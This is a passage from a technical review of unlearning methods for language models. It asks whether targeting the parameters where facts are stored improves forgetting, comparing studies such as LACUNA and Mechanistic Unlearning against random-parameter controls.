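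The largest difference was in general damage to the bigger model. SimNPO lowered MMLU accuracy by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of data, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5. But the oracle also changed different weights, changed far fewer of them, and used another training objective. LACUNA has no control that applies gradient difference to the same number of random weights, so it can't show how much of the oracle's success came from targeting the right ones.

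The retain test was also fairly easy, because the forget and retain sets always contained different types of data, such as email addresses and licence numbers. A model could pass by refusing to give anyone's email address. The types were kept different because some methods did badly when they were the same.

Lee and colleagues did include an equal-sized random control and found no advantage for the oracle. This may be because they had first trained every weight on the retained authors, so their planted vectors also carried knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. In LACUNA, the retained people's data was stored in separate weights, so the oracle could not overwrite it directly.

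### Where facts are and where to change them

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) ran equal-sized random controls on LACUNA's larger model. It compared ten ways of choosing value vectors, including random choice, and scored each by the forgetting it caused minus the damage elsewhere.

| Data | Unlearning method | Rank of random vectors, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Based on TOFU | NPO | 3rd |
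| Based on TOFU | SimNPO | 3rd |
| LACUNA | NPO | 9th |
| LACUNA | SimNPO | 10th |

The TOFU results agree with those of Lee and colleagues, but on LACUNA the choice of vectors clearly mattered. The successful scoring rules can't have worked by finding vectors with more planted weights, since these weights were scattered randomly and every vector has about the same number. They may have found vectors whose planted weights changed most during training, or vectors that the model uses more. A score meant to identify where facts are stored ranked only sixth with both unlearning methods. The rule that ranked first under NPO ranked eighth under SimNPO, so the best choice also depended on the unlearning method.

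In another experiment, Qian and colleagues planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in its original weights or in a LoRA, a set of small trainable matrices added to those weights. Their localisation score distinguished the two locations with an AUC of 0.981. They then tried unlearning each fact by changing the original weights and by changing the LoRA. Changing the LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, so the better place to intervene matched the fact's location in only 17 cases. In this experiment, the type of update mattered far more than where the fact was stored.

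### Is planted knowledge like natural knowledge?

In ordinary training, every weight can change in response to every text. Unlike randomly planted facts, natural facts may therefore share weights with each other or gather in layers that do a particular job. Planting also restricts what a model can learn. When Boglioni and colleagues used only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models memorised too little personal data to be useful, and even at 5% they memorised less than models trained without restrictions. Lee and colleagues chose 10% partly because training then worked about as well as when every weight could change, but they acknowledge that their findings may not generalise.

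This objection weakens both results. LACUNA's oracle probably shows the most that knowing the location can help, because natural knowledge would rarely be so neatly separated. A random tenth of the value vectors has no common function, so the failure of Lee and colleagues' oracle doesn't show that targeting a functional part of the model would also fail.

Some evidence comes from knowledge that models acquired naturally. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked which words each value vector makes more likely, and used this to identify vectors that encode a recognisable concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

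### Targeting the layers that look up facts

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case for choosing parameters by function. It distinguishes MLP blocks that look up a fact about a subject from later components that extract the fact and turn it into an answer. If unlearning changes only the extraction, the model may still retrieve the fact by another route when asked a different question.

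They studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a dataset of athletes and their sports. To find the lookup blocks, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and selected the MLP blocks in the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. In Gemma-7B, these were layers 2 to 7. Causal tracing and a faster approximation of it mostly identified later layers.

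The table shows the results of trying to make models forget which athletes play basketball. The first three sets contain the same number of parameters.

| Parameters updated | Basketball, original prompt | Other sports | Basketball, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup blocks | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
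| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| All parameters | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The random control is the same size as the lookup blocks, but unlearning there caused less forgetting. The model still gave the right sport 95.2% of the time on the original prompt, so its high multiple-choice score is not evidence about whether unlearning at random locations is fragile. The learning rate may explain the weak forgetting. Guo and colleagues tuned it for the lookup blocks, for causal tracing and for unrestricted training, but gave the random components the rate chosen for causal tracing. They also found that the best rate depends heavily on which parameters are trained.

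Updating all MLP blocks or all parameters did remove the answers, so these are better comparisons. Updating only the lookup blocks gave the lowest multiple-choice score, 11.0%, but the test offered four sports, so guessing would score about 25%. The lower score suggests that the model had learned to avoid "basketball". Both unrestricted versions scored closer to 25%.

Guo and colleagues' editing experiments avoid this problem because the model must give a specific new answer. After edits to the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, updating the lookup blocks beat causal tracing and unrestricted training by more than 40 points on multiple-choice questions about the new sport. It also beat a closer control that updated the same number of randomly chosen MLP blocks, using the learning rate tuned for the lookup blocks. That control might have done better with its own learning rate, but the result is still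 good evidence that the choice of blocks affects how well an edit carries over to a new format.

The relearning results are weaker. When Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, the models recovered up to 63% of the other half after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup blocks. However, edits to random components, edits to random MLP blocks and unrestricted training all worked nearly as well as edits to the lookup blocks. The results therefore count against using causal tracing more than they support using the lookup blocks.

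In a further experiment, they zeroed weights instead of training them and varied how many they zeroed, which comes closer to comparing whole trade-off curves. Zeroing weights in the lookup blocks stopped the model from giving the basketball answers to multiple-choice questions and lowered MMLU accuracy less than the other methods did. With a broader set of facts, MMLU accuracy hardly differed between methods, and tests with paraphrased prompts showed no significant differences.

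These findings are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also found that nearly all their editing methods did about equally well on the training prompts. The differences appeared when they changed the question format, which Lee and colleagues did not test. A change in an early lookup block alters the information that every later component receives, so it should affect many kinds of question, while a change near the output may affect only one. Location may therefore matter little for suppressing an answer to one kind of question, but more for suppressing it across all of them. Repeating Lee and colleagues' oracle experiment with multiple-choice questions and relearning, at equal retention, would test this.

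### Giving knowledge a location during training

If natural knowledge has no convenient location, developers could choose one for it during training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) train selected knowledge into chosen parameters so that developers can remove it later. Boglioni and colleagues adapted this kind of gradient masking for LACUNA and suggest confining sensitive data the same way when a model has to train on it.

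As with other unlearning methods, a fair test has to compare forgetting at equal retain loss. Deleting parameters also makes the model smaller. Deleting the same number of ordinary parameters from the same model would show how much of the damage comes from the reduced size alone.
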